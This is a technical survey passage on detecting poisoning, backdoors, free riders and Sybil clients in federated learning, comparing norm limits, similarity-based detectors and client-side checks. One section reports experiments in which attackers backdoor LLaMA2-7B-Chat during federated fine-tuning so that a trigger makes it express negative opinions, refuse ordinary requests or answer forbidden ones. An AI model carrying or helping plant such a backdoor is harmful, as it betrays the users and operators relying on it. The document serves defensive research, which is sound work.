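A correctly calculated threshold can still miss attackers whose updates have norms no larger than honest ones. Researchers estimate how often this happens by simulating federations in which they choose which clients are hostile, so they can check whether each alarm is correct. Norm limits did well in early simulations. Later attacks used updates with ordinary norms, and many detectors published in 2025 and 2026 instead compare the directions of updates or look for clients that resemble one another.

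### Two early tests of norm limits

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), which calculated how far colluding attackers must scale up their updates, also tested norm limits. It used handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, each acting as a client, with 30 clients in each round. The attackers wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. With one hostile client in every round (about 3.3% of the total), the backdoor succeeded under plain averaging. A norm limit of 3 largely stopped it and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary digits.

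In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) studied how much attackers could reduce a model's overall accuracy under conditions resembling a real deployment, using handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records. Earlier experiments often made 20% to 50% of clients hostile. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues thought a realistic maximum was 0.1% for attackers who corrupt training data and 0.01% for attackers who also control what the phones send. At those percentages, they found federated learning highly robust, even with defences that need little computation, such as a norm limit.

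Most later experiments use much higher shares of hostile clients. If 0.1% of phones are hostile and each round includes 50 phones, a hostile phone appears about once every 20 rounds. In a group of ten hospitals, one hostile member makes up 10% of every round. The recent studies below use 10 to 50 clients, up to 40% of them hostile, so their results apply more to small groups of organisations than to phones and don't overturn the 2022 result.

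The attacks have also changed, and an attacker who knows a norm limit can stay within it. *Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense* (Berns, Akai et al., 2025) rejects norm clipping for this reason. Four other recent studies measure something else instead. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo et al., 2025) looks for clients with flipped labels. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal et al., 2025) groups clients by how similar their models are. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) presents Horus, a system that examines the internal structure of each update. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) protects language models during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task.

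| Study | Signal | Who the server excludes | Clients | Hostile share | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sameera and colleagues | Direction of the last layer's gradient | Clients far from the average of early clean rounds | 50, half of them in each round | 5–25% | Measured through the model's accuracy |
| Mármol Campos and colleagues | Similarity between clients' simplified weights | The smaller of two groups | 50 | 0–40% | 73–100% of clients classified correctly when attackers are present |
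| Zhang and colleagues | Singular values of a small trained matrix | Clients above the round's 95th percentile | 10 | 20% | Measured through the model's accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Links between clients with similar updates | Clients outside the main cluster | 10 | Up to 40% | 95.5% detection, 2.3% false alarms |

### Comparing directions

The usual measure of whether two updates point the same way is cosine similarity:

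$$\text{similarity}(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates in opposite directions. The updates (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) have a similarity of −1, but a norm check cannot distinguish them because both have norm 1.

GShield begins with 5, 10 or 15 "safe" rounds that contain no attackers. In each one, the server splits the clients into two groups by the similarity of their last-layer gradients and keeps the denser group. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarity scores. After the safe rounds, it accepts a client with score $s_i$ only if

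$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z,$$

where $z$ is a fixed limit. If $\mu$ is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 2, the server rejects a client with a score of 0.3, but also one with 0.9, because a client can be too similar to the others as well as too different.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on two sets of network-traffic records and two sets of images. Their attackers relabelled every example of one class as another, and the main measure was recall, the share of that class that the final model still recognised. These are the results on one of the traffic datasets, CIC-Darknet2020, after five safe rounds:

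| Hostile share | Recall with GShield | Recall with the best of four older defences |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5% | 36.2% |
| 10% | 88.4% | 79.9% |
| 15% | 88.9% | 53.2% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 0.2% |

GShield's advantage with 20% and 25% hostile clients is too large to be luck. The smaller differences are less certain. More attackers should do more damage, but the older defences did much better with 10% hostile clients than with 5%, so results probably vary a lot between runs. According to the study's abstract, GShield improves accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%. That range matches the gaps between GShield and the older defences only in the 5% row. The gap was smaller on the other datasets. With 25% hostile clients and five safe rounds, GShield's recall was 92.3% on pictures of clothing, against 88.8% for the best alternative, and 97.9% on handwritten digits, against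 87.3%.

FedGraph relies on attackers sending similar updates. Chen and colleagues noticed that hostile clients who fine-tune a language model towards the same backdoor send very similar updates, while those from honest clients with different texts vary more. Their server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the other clients in the graph.

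Suppose four of ten clients are attackers who all link to one another, while the six honest clients have no links. Each attacker then has three links. The honest clients form a cluster because none of them has links, even though their updates differ. The server looks for a cluster of at least six clients and gives zero weight to everyone outside it, in this case the attackers. A single attacker among scattered honest clients would also have no links, so its three numbers would look like theirs.

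Chen and colleagues ran 20 rounds of fine-tuning with ten clients, using three language models of about seven billion parameters each. They measured detection on one of these, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which the attackers were training to express negative opinions when a trigger phrase appeared. Across five kinds of backdoor, FedGraph flagged 92.5% to 100% of hostile updates and 0% to 5% of honest ones. FLAME, an older defence that also groups updates by similarity, flagged honest updates more often (40% to 61%) than hostile ones (8% to 31%).

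These rates come from few examples. Over 20 rounds, four hostile clients send 80 updates and six honest clients send 120, and nearly all the published rates correspond to whole numbers of updates out of those totals. A false alarm rate of 5% therefore means that six honest updates were wrongly flagged. The similarity threshold made little difference above 0.8. At 0.9, average detection was 96% and the false alarm rate was 2%. At 0.7, detection fell to 85% and false alarms rose to 8.3%.

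GShield and FedGraph make opposite assumptions about agreement among updates. In its safe rounds, GShield treats the densest group of updates as honest, which works because no attackers are present. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the densest group usually came from the attackers. An operator therefore needs to know how much honest clients normally agree on the task before treating agreement or disagreement as a warning.

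### Copies of honest updates

Update norms cannot be used to detect the mimic attack, in which hostile clients all copy one honest client's update. Comparing the clients' updates with each other exposes the copies immediately, because identical updates have a similarity of exactly 1.

Mármol Campos and colleagues tested this attack and five others on handwritten characters from 50 writers, over 50 rounds of training. Their method first replaces each weight with one of 45 symbols according to its size, a step meant to exaggerate meaningful differences and remove small ones. It then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients. If a clustering algorithm finds more than one group, the server splits the clients in two and excludes the smaller group.

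Without the symbols, the method classified every client correctly under the mimic attack at all four shares of hostile clients, from 10% to 40%. With them, accuracy fell from 94% at a 10% share to 82% at 40%. Mármol Campos and colleagues kept the symbols because they helped against the two most sophisticated attacks, min-max and min-sum. With 40% hostile clients, the symbols raised accuracy from about 93% to 97% for min-max and to 99% for min-sum. Both versions classified every client correctly under three simpler attacks, including flipped labels, whenever attackers were present.

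### Looking inside an update

Zhang and colleagues wanted a signal that works even when clients train different kinds of model, whose updates have different shapes and can't be compared directly. Their clients use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a layer's original weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two small trained matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The detector uses only the singular values of $A$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The main setup has eight. The five largest make up 95% of the total if the values are 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but 62.5% if all eight are equal. The detector combines this share with a second measure of how evenly the values are spread, and gives a high score to any client far above or below the round's average.

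Zhang and colleagues tested Horus on three image datasets under six attacks, with three degrees of difference between clients' data. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of the 54 combinations. Its average lead over the best alternative was 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes.

The detection rule can explain only part of this. The server excludes clients that score above the round's 95th percentile, and at most one of ten clients can do so. Two clients attacked in each round from round 20 on, so the rule could catch at most half of the attackers. In each of the 19 earlier rounds, it would have excluded an honest client. Horus also gives more weight to updates that line up with the previous round's main direction. Under one attack, removing this weighting lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 45.4%.

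Adding signals can make a detector worse. Under the same attack, accuracy was 48.4% when the detector used $A$, 37.6% when it used $B$ and 39.8% when it used both. Zhang and colleagues explain that $B$ fluctuates a lot even in honest clients, so a detector that uses it excludes too many of them. The best balance between the two parts of the score also depended on the attack, which an operator would not know in advance.

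Berns and colleagues use simpler statistics. For each layer of a small language model, they compute the mean, median, spread, extremes and number of outlying weights, then train a classifier on these to recognise poisoned runs. In the poisoned runs, one client in ten had 10% of its film reviews mislabelled. The classifiers were right 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 69% to 82% for classifiers given only one raw weight per layer. But there were only 20 training runs. The weaker classifiers' scores correspond to a test set of 39 examples, so several examples must have come from the same run, and the classifiers may have been tested on runs that also supplied some of their training data. The method also classifies the training run as a whole, so it doesn't show the operator which client to exclude.

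### What length still adds

A client can multiply its whole update by 100 without changing the update's cosine similarity to other updates or the proportions of its singular values. For example, the updates (3, 4) and (300, 400) have a cosine similarity of 1, although their norms are 5 and 500. A coordinator that checks only similarity and singular value proportions could therefore accept an update large enough to take over the model. A norm limit would shrink that update to ordinary size, whatever its direction.

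None of the four studies tests a detector that uses direction, similarity and history both with and without a norm limit, so none shows how much protection the limit adds. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out update norms because honest norms vary with the amount of data, the learning rate and the stage of training. Their attackers multiplied updates by only 1.2, a difference that would be hard to see among honest clients with datasets of different sizes.

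The nearest evidence comes from two older defences that check both the length and the direction of gradients. SignGuard flags a client if the ratio of its gradient norm to the round's median norm falls outside a fixed range. It also groups clients by the signs of their gradients, flags the smallest group, and clips the remaining gradients to the median norm. In Mármol Campos and colleagues' tests, it classified 85% to 90% of clients correctly when attackers flipped labels. Under the min-max attack, its accuracy fell from 83% to 64% as the share of hostile clients grew. When 40% of clients are hostile, flagging nobody classifies 60% of all clients correctly, so by then SignGuard was only slightly better than no detection. Nobody tested its norm filter separately, so the results do not show whether the norm filter or the sign filter failed.

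LASA, the other combined defence, checks both the size and the direction of each layer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it came within two to five percentage points of Horus when attackers flipped labels. Under min-max, an attack designed to keep both size and direction within their normal range, LASA reached only 35.1% with moderately uneven data, against 51.2% for Horus and 45.3% for a plain median.

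The value of tracking each client's history is just as hard to judge from these tests. Mármol Campos and colleagues picked new attackers at random in every round, so a client's record did not predict its later behaviour. This put FedDMC, a defence that averages past and present verdicts on each client, at a disadvantage. A real hospital with a compromised computer would probably stay compromised for many rounds, so its record would be useful.

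On this evidence, a norm limit is worth using because it takes little computation and stops oversized updates that the other signals don't detect. However, whether a client's update exceeds the limit is weak evidence of whether that client is hostile.

### The damage that gets through

Even a detector with few errors can leave a good deal of damage if the server averages the remaining updates. Mármol Campos and colleagues' character-recognition model was 84.5% accurate without attackers or defences. When 40% of clients sent copies of an honest update, the detector classified 82% of clients correctly, but the model's accuracy fell to 59.2% under ordinary averaging. Accuracy was 81.5% when the server kept the detector but, instead of averaging, chose for each weight the value around which the clients' values were most concentrated.

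The same second layer was not enough on its own. Under the min-max, min-sum and LIE attacks, accuracy fell to about 78% as the share of hostile clients grew, compared with about 83% when the server also excluded the clients it had flagged.

For language models, the damage depended on what the attackers wanted. The following figures show how often LLaMA2-7B-Chat did what they intended when the trigger was present, as a range over five kinds of backdoor:

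| Attackers' goal | Plain averaging | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Express negative opinions | 44–92% | 0% |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 40–91% | 0–18% |
| Answer forbidden requests | 43–57% | 1–21% |
| Misjudge film reviews | 67–74% | 37–46% |

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10%, but several of these results are higher. The last row makes FedGraph look less effective than it was. Its model gave the attackers' preferred answer to 34–45% of film reviews even without the trigger, so the trigger had little effect. With plain averaging, the trigger raised that rate from 37–51% to 67–74%.

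Fine-tuning also appears to have damaged the models' writing, with or without the defence. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a good model of this size usually scores below about 20 on ordinary English. Plain averaging scored about 256,000. FedGraph scored far lower, at 353, but that still suggests either a poor model or an unusual way of measuring perplexity. A low rate of successful attacks is less reassuring if the model also performs poorly on ordinary tasks.

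### Honest clients with unusual data

Researchers usually create differences between simulated clients by dealing out each class of data according to a Dirichlet distribution, which has a setting $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ gives each client a lopsided selection, such as mostly cats and almost no dogs, while a large one gives everyone a similar mix. Chen and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and averaged FedGraph's results over five backdoors:

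| Clients' data | Hostile updates flagged | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Very uneven ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 85.3% | 5.0% |
| Uneven ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 93.6% | 2.8% |
| Main experiments ($\alpha = 0.9$) | 95.5% | 2.3% |
| Fairly even ($\alpha = 10$) | 98.3% | 1.0% |
| Nearly identical ($\alpha = 100$) | 98.3% | 0.7% |
| Identical mix | 91.8% | 3.0% |

False alarms rose about sevenfold from the most even Dirichlet setting to the most uneven. The worst case was a backdoor called Sleeper at $\alpha = 0.1$, where FedGraph flagged 56% of hostile updates and 15% of honest ones. Nearly identical and fully identical data mixes should give almost the same result, so the difference of 6.5 percentage points between their detection rates is probably due to chance, which suggests the rates are imprecise.

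False alarms can also be most frequent when nobody is attacking. In Mármol Campos and colleagues' tests without hostile clients, the detector classified only 76% to 82% of clients correctly. All the errors must have been false alarms, so the detector excluded 18% to 24% of honest clients, or 9 to 12 of the 50 in an average round. The clustering algorithm had found groups among people with different handwriting and treated the smaller group as attackers.

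The detector performed poorly when attackers were few and well hidden. With five attackers among 50 clients and the min-max attack, it classified 72.6% of clients correctly, while flagging nobody would have classified 90% correctly. It made about 14 mistakes per round. At most five of these can have been missed attackers, so it flagged at least 19% of honest clients, and at least 73% of the clients it excluded were honest. When 20% or more of clients were hostile, the attackers formed their own group and the detector classified at least 97% of clients correctly.

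The studies do not identify the honest clients that their detectors excluded, but a rule that removes the smaller group will tend to remove clients whose data resemble few others', such as a writer with unusual handwriting or the only children's hospital in a consortium. GShield does this even while defining normal behaviour. In the safe rounds, when every client is honest, it splits them into two groups and leaves the less dense group out of both the model and the baseline. If the excluded clients send similar updates later, the server will compare those updates with a baseline that omits their earlier ones.

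Overall accuracy barely reflects this kind of harm. When there were no attackers, Mármol Campos and colleagues' detector excluded about a fifth of honest clients, yet the model's accuracy was only about one percentage point below the 84.5% reached without a defence. But if a rare class makes up 1% of the test data, a model can fail to recognise any of it and lose only one point of accuracy. In Sameera and colleagues' results for the second network-traffic dataset, with 25% hostile clients, a model trained with an older defence called Krum had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.975 out of 1, but it recognised only 54% of the attacked class.

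Testing the model on each client's own data is more informative. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared the two LoRA matrices as signals. Average accuracy on that data was 71.0% with the stable matrix $A$ and 63.4% with the noisier $B$. They attribute the lower accuracy with $B$ to the exclusion of healthy clients. An average can still hide poor accuracy at one hospital, so an operator would also need to check the lowest scores and count how often each client is flagged.

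### Exploding gradients from faulty settings

Norms are more useful for finding accidents than attacks, because faults aren't designed to stay within a limit. One common fault is an exploding gradient, which grows from layer to layer as it is computed backwards through the network. A single training step can then move the model far in a useless direction.

Bogacka, Danilenka and Wasielewska-Michniewska (2023), in *Diagnosing Machine Learning Problems in Federated Learning Systems*, came across this problem while choosing a network layout for a project on building-site safety and vehicle inspection. They compared four layouts in simulation on photographs of German traffic signs. In one layout, 100 clients reported to five intermediate servers, 20 to each, and the main server combined the results after every 20 local steps. The layout's accuracy dropped suddenly at several points. The accuracy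 curve was an average of three runs, and each drop came from a different run.

In the run they examined, the test error of one group of 20 clients began to rise at step 201, just after the main server had combined the models, and started to fall after step 221, when the server combined them again. The team then roughly measured update size by adding up the differences between the weights each client received and the weights it had after training. The total jumped in the same group at the same steps, and they concluded that gradients had exploded. They suspected that the frequent averaging within groups had interfered with Adam, the method that set the size of each training step. They then clipped gradients at 1.0 and reported better results after changing the settings.

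An operator who saw only the norms might have suspected 20 colluding attackers. But the clients shared an intermediate server, and the trouble started and ended when the main server combined the models, which pointed to a fault. The example also shows why a monitor needs to compare norms with earlier rounds. A limit based on the round's median will flag clients with exploding gradients if they are a fifth of the total, but it may flag nobody if gradients explode everywhere, because the median rises too.

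In a follow-up paper, *Gradient Scale Monitoring for Federated Learning Systems* (2024), the same researchers simulated exploding gradients, vanishing gradients (which become too small for the model to learn) and stable ones. For each case, they plotted the average gradient in every layer and a measure called the gradient scale coefficient, which each client can compute locally. They judged these measures by how clear the plots were and how much computing they needed, so the work gives engineers a way to diagnose a fault but no tested alarm threshold.

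### Clients that check the coordinator

Clients can use gradient norms to look for a dishonest coordinator. In an active gradient inversion attack, the coordinator sends selected clients an altered model designed to make their updates reveal the training data. Some of these models produce unusually small gradients for most of a client's examples, which the client can notice before it sends back an update.

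Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, turned this into a rule. Each client keeps the model from the last round in which it took part. When a new model arrives, the client computes the gradient norm of each of its examples under both models and looks for three signs:

- The average norm has fallen by more than 50%.
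- The standard deviation of the norms has fallen by more than 20%.
- The average norm is less than a tenth of its earlier value.

The client refuses to train if it finds at least two of the three signs. Suppose the average norm was previously 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.5. If the new model gives 1.8 and 0.45, none of the signs is present. If it gives 0.1 and 0.05, all three are. An average below a tenth of the old one always meets the first condition as well, so a drop that large is enough to make the client refuse.

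Carletti and colleagues combined this rule with two other checks, one for unnatural patterns in the model's weights and one for sudden changes in its errors on the client's data. They tested four attacks in 22 set-ups with 10 or 100 clients and ran each set-up ten times. The combined checks caught every attack. The average false alarm rate was below 1% in 19 of the 22 set-ups but reached 24.3% and 33.9% in two of those with ten clients. Carletti and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the check on errors. Less sensitive settings reduced the two rates to 3.7% and 4.1% and still caught nearly every attack.

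Even a 4.1% false alarm rate would be a nuisance, because a client would refuse about eight honest models over 200 rounds. If the coordinator attacked once in that time, only about one alarm in nine would be correct. The published rates don't show how well the norm rule would do on its own. For SEER, the attack that the norm rule targets, the combined false alarm rate was 7.3% in one set-up and below 1% in the other five. The norm rule also needs the most computation of the three checks, because the client has to compute a gradient for every example under two models.

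A coordinator can also cheat without altering the model's weights directly. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2025) studies a coordinator that secretly leaves other clients out of the average it returns to its target. The target's model then memorises the target's own data, which makes it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. An attacker's score on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.51 to 0.70 for handwritten digits and from 0.75 to 0.97 for medical images.

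If the coordinator cheats by averaging only one client's model, without adjusting the result, that client gets back exactly what it sent, and the zero distance between the two models exposes the cheating. But many coordinators use an optimiser that adjusts each step according to earlier ones, so the returned model differs from the client's even when the coordinator is cheating. El Mestari and colleagues conclude that distance thresholds fail completely in such systems.

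They propose that clients mark their own data instead. In one version, a client deliberately mislabels a few examples of its rarest class, trains on them and checks whether the returned model has learned the wrong labels too. If the coordinator averages the updates honestly, the error should mostly disappear. If the client's own model repeats 90% of the wrong labels and the returned one repeats 85%, the coordinator has probably given that client's update far too much weight. When the coordinator targeted a single client, the three versions of the test detected the attack within one or two rounds, with F1 scores of up to 0.7.

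That score is too low for a client to treat one alarm as proof. The test also requires honest clients to send slightly poisoned updates, which an honest coordinator's detector could wrongly flag as an attack. El Mestari and colleagues choose the rarest class partly to reduce that risk.

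## Experiments on dropouts, free riders and delays

The coordinator can check an update's length or direction only if the client sends one. It can also record how reliably each client sends updates, how much those updates improve the model, and how long each round takes.

### Testing a low delivery rate

If clients normally deliver 92% of the time, a hospital selected 40 times should return 36.8 updates on average. If every selection has the same chance of success and failures are independent, the number delivered has a standard deviation of

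$$\sqrt{40 \times 0.92 \times 0.08} \approx 1.72.$$

A hospital that delivers only 30 updates is 6.8 short, or about four standard deviations. The exact binomial probability of a shortfall that large is about 1 in 1,000, so a coordinator that ran this test on 300 honest clients would raise at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. A bell curve gives a probability of about 1 in 27,000, which is far too low because the curve fits badly this close to the maximum of 40.

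Failures often have shared causes, which break the test's assumptions. Suppose two-thirds of rounds run at night, when clients deliver 98% of the time, and the rest run in working hours, when busy networks reduce this to 80%. The overall rate is still 92%. But a hospital selected 40 times, all in working hours, would be expected to deliver only 32 times, so 30 would be unremarkable.

Long outages cause a similar problem. If the 40 selections fall on five days, eight a day, and the hospital has an 8% chance of losing its connection for a whole day, it still delivers 36.8 updates on average. The chance that it delivers 30 or fewer rises from 0.1% to 5.4%, because two days offline are enough.

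The coordinator can correct for time of day by comparing each client with the others selected in the same rounds. It can count each outage at a single hospital once, however many rounds the hospital missed.

### What a missing client does to the model

The harm from a low delivery rate depends on whose data is missing. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025) simulated four to ten organisations training image classifiers for 20 rounds. In most tests, the client with the most data took part in only two rounds. In the main four-client test on CIFAR-10, that client held about 41% of the images and four-fifths of the examples in two of the ten classes.

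The model improved while this client was present and got worse again within a few rounds after the client left. Taking part in the last two rounds therefore helped the final model more than taking part in the first two.

The absence also distorted the evaluation. Clients usually test the shared model on their own data, so when a client drops out, the evaluation loses that client's test data. If a model is right 90% of the time at three hospitals and 50% of the time at a fourth of equal size, its average accuracy is 80%. When the fourth hospital drops out, the reported average rises to 90%, even though the model has not improved.

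Stricker and colleagues found this bias on CIFAR-10. It almost disappeared on CIFAR-100 when the remaining clients still held examples of every class, even though the combined test set shrank from 4,311 images to 1,850. A coordinator can avoid mistaking the effect of a dropout for an improvement in the model by comparing accuracy between two rounds only across clients that reported in both.

The follow-up *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026) found the same bias in tabular records and solar-power forecasts. A client's late return usually helped, but on one tabular dataset it made the final model worse. The returning client had the most data, mostly from one class, and shifted the model towards that class. When only one client had data from some classes, the timing of its absence hardly mattered.

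The shared model also performed much worse on the missing client's own data. Adding clients with similar data reduced this drop, while adding clients with new classes could increase it. A missed update therefore matters less when several other clients have similar data, but a delivery rate does not measure that similarity.

### Attackers who block other clients

A client can also drop out because someone interferes with its connection. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls part of the network, such as a router, and wants the model to fail on one class. Encryption hides the contents of the updates but not who sends them, and the attacker can obtain each new shared model by joining as a client.

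After every round, the attacker measures how much the model's error on the target class has fallen and credits every client that took part. Over many rounds, the clients with useful data tend to get the highest average scores. In the tests below, 15 clients held the target class, and the attacker watched for 30 rounds before blocking the five highest scorers. The figures show the final accuracy on that class:

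| Task | No blocking | Five random clients blocked | Five chosen clients blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying short texts (60 clients) | 53% | 54% | 6% |
| Recognising clothing (60 clients) | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| Recognising digits (100 clients) | 80% | 82% | 78% |

The attack worked best on text because the useful clients were easier to find. When the attacker picked 15 clients after 30 rounds, an average of 10 of the picks were correct for text, compared with fewer than five for digits. In the encrypted tests, overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average.

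Tracking each client's delivery rate would expose the attack much sooner. If clients normally deliver 92% of the time, the chance of three misses in a row is about 1 in 2,000. With 10 of 60 clients selected per round, a blocked client would reach three misses after about 18 rounds. If the coordinator recorded only totals, the average delivery rate would fall from 92% to about 84%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a poor network.

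Clipping updates does not make up for the data lost when an attacker blocks clients. In a digit-recognition experiment where the attacker could read the traffic and the server clipped updates, accuracy on the target class fell from 80% to 59% with seven clients blocked, to 66% with seven poisoners, and to 40% with both.

Severi and colleagues propose that the server score clients as the attacker does and select the most helpful ones twice as often. In a test on text data, this raised accuracy on the target class above its level before the attack. However, the defense requires knowing which class is at risk and having examples of it.

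### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

The contribution value defined earlier is a leave-one-out score, because it compares the model with and without one client. This score can be misleading when clients hold similar data. Suppose hospitals A and B have equivalent records, while C has a type of scan that neither of them has. Different combinations improve the model's accuracy by these amounts:

| Hospitals included | Gain in percentage points |
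|---|---|
| A alone, B alone, or A and B | 20 |
| C alone | 10 |
| A and C, or B and C | 30 |
| All three | 30 |

Removing only hospital A does not lower accuracy because hospital B can replace it, and A can likewise replace B. Their leave-one-out scores are therefore both 0, while C's is 10. An operator who excluded both A and B for scoring 0 would lower accuracy by 20 points.

A Shapley score, which comes from game theory, averages what a client adds over every order in which the clients could join. Write $v(S)$ for the gain from a group of clients $S$. With $n$ clients, client $i$'s score is

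$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Three hospitals, A, B and C, can join in six orders. Hospital A adds 20 points in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its score, the average over all six, is 10. B's score is also 10, as is C's, because C always adds 10 points. The scores sum to 30, the total gain.

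Calculating contribution scores exactly requires valuing every possible group of clients, which means 1,024 groups for ten clients and more than a million for twenty. In practice, operators estimate the scores by sampling some of the orders in which clients could join. They combine updates the clients have already sent to avoid retraining the model, but the server still needs test data.

A participant can also raise its total Shapley score by registering false identities. If A registers a second account with the same data, each of the three equivalent accounts scores 6.7, so A's total rises from 10 to 13.3 and B's falls to 6.7.

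Stricker and colleagues tested whether these scores predict the damage from losing a client. In their 2025 tests, losing the client with the highest score did the most immediate damage, but the scores ranked the other clients less reliably. In the 2026 tests, the client with the lowest score in one group had very different data from the rest, and the model performed best without it. The scores did not reliably rank the other clients, and one client's score rose from −0.026 to 0.049 between two consecutive rounds. Scores from one or two rounds are therefore weak grounds for excluding or paying a client.

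### Free riders

A free rider needs an update that takes little work and looks honest. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, studied a simple way to make one, which is to send back the most recent change in the shared model:

$$\Delta_{\text{fake}} = w_t - w_{t-1}.$$

This is the previous round's average update, so it usually points in a useful direction. Lin and colleagues expect it to pass most checks that look for a drop in accuracy on test data. Leave-one-out scoring could also miss it, since the copied change may improve the model slightly.

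One experiment simulated 100 clients training on handwritten digits, with a free rider that submitted a copy of the previous average update instead of training. It tracked the standard deviation of the values in each update, which is nearly proportional to the update norm when those values average close to zero. When clients held similar data and the server applied the average update in full, the free rider's standard deviation mostly overlapped with the other clients' for the first ten rounds. When clients held different digits, their updates partly cancelled in the average, so the copied update was noticeably smaller. The free rider could correct for this by adding random noise.

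Lin and colleagues built a detector that uses a neural network to compress each update and estimate how unusual it is, taking into account the spread of the update's values. In the main tests, it separated a single free rider from the 99 honest clients. With 20 free riders who added noise, no threshold separated them from the honest clients.

Random client selection made free riders easier to catch. When clients take part only occasionally, the shared models they receive are several rounds apart. A free rider that submits the difference between two of these models as its update sends several rounds of changes at once. In a test with 20 free riders, these oversized updates exposed all of them.

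Free riders mostly slow training and leave the final model much the same. If a share $f$ of equally weighted clients returns the model unchanged, each round moves the model $1-f$ times as far as it would without free riders. With 90% of clients free riding, it moves a tenth as far.

*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proved under simplifying assumptions that training with free riders still converges on average to the honest clients' model. In the paper's experiments, five honest clients trained alongside one, five or 45 free riders. Final accuracy was similar each time, although training with 45 free riders was extremely slow. The main harms are slower training and unearned benefits for the free riders, so checking the finished model's accuracy will probably not expose them.

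### Clients that stop training partway through

An organisation may also train honestly at first and stop later. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) tested clients that stopped after two rounds. In an older defence, each client reports how often each weight in one layer changed by more than the layer's average. The defence adds up these counts over the whole run, so the honest early rounds help to hide the later cheating.

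Nakamura's detector judges each round separately. The server keeps past shared models, so it can calculate the pattern a client would report if it had copied the latest change. It then looks for clients whose reports resemble that pattern and for clients that differ from the rest. In tests with ten clients, one of them a free rider, the average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data mix and attack.

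Lin and colleagues' detector did much worse in the same tests. Its F1 score ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 on handwritten digits spread evenly between clients. Nakamura suggests this may be partly because the clients' data changed between the detector's training and the test. That could also happen in a real federation as its members collect new records.

The new detector raises many more false alarms when there are no free riders. In that case, it flagged 8.8% of honest updates on census records and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or about one client per round. With one free rider among ten clients on CIFAR-10, the published precision implies a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. Mármol Campos and colleagues' clustering detector had the same weakness.

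A client could also learn what a normal report looks like during its honest rounds and forge one later. Nakamura suggests changing the layer that clients report on. A free rider would then have to learn to imitate many layers, which in a large model might take more work than honest training.

### One actor posing as many clients

False identities make poisoning much easier when every client has equal weight. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding one digit. They then added fake clients that labelled ones as sevens. The model classified 35.9% of ones as sevens with one fake client and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

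Their defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. It can add up each client's updates over all rounds, so that a shared goal becomes clearer than the noise in any single round. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest cosine similarity to any other client. In the simplest case, where at least one client resembles nobody, the client's weight is

$$\ln\frac{1-v_i}{v_i} + 0.5,$$

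with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. A client with a similarity above about 0.62 has no influence, and one with a similarity below about 0.38 has full weight.

The method stopped an attack by 990 fake clients against ten honest ones, even though Fung and colleagues had turned off its long-term history for that test. It did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers for it to resemble. In one test on network traffic, it also wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker.

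Attackers can make their updates look different without changing their combined effect. Suppose two fake clients both want to push the model by (1, 0). If they send (1, 2) and (1, −2), the total is still (2, 0), but their cosine similarity is −0.6. Comparing every pair of updates also takes a lot of computation in large groups, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. Ten clients form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million.

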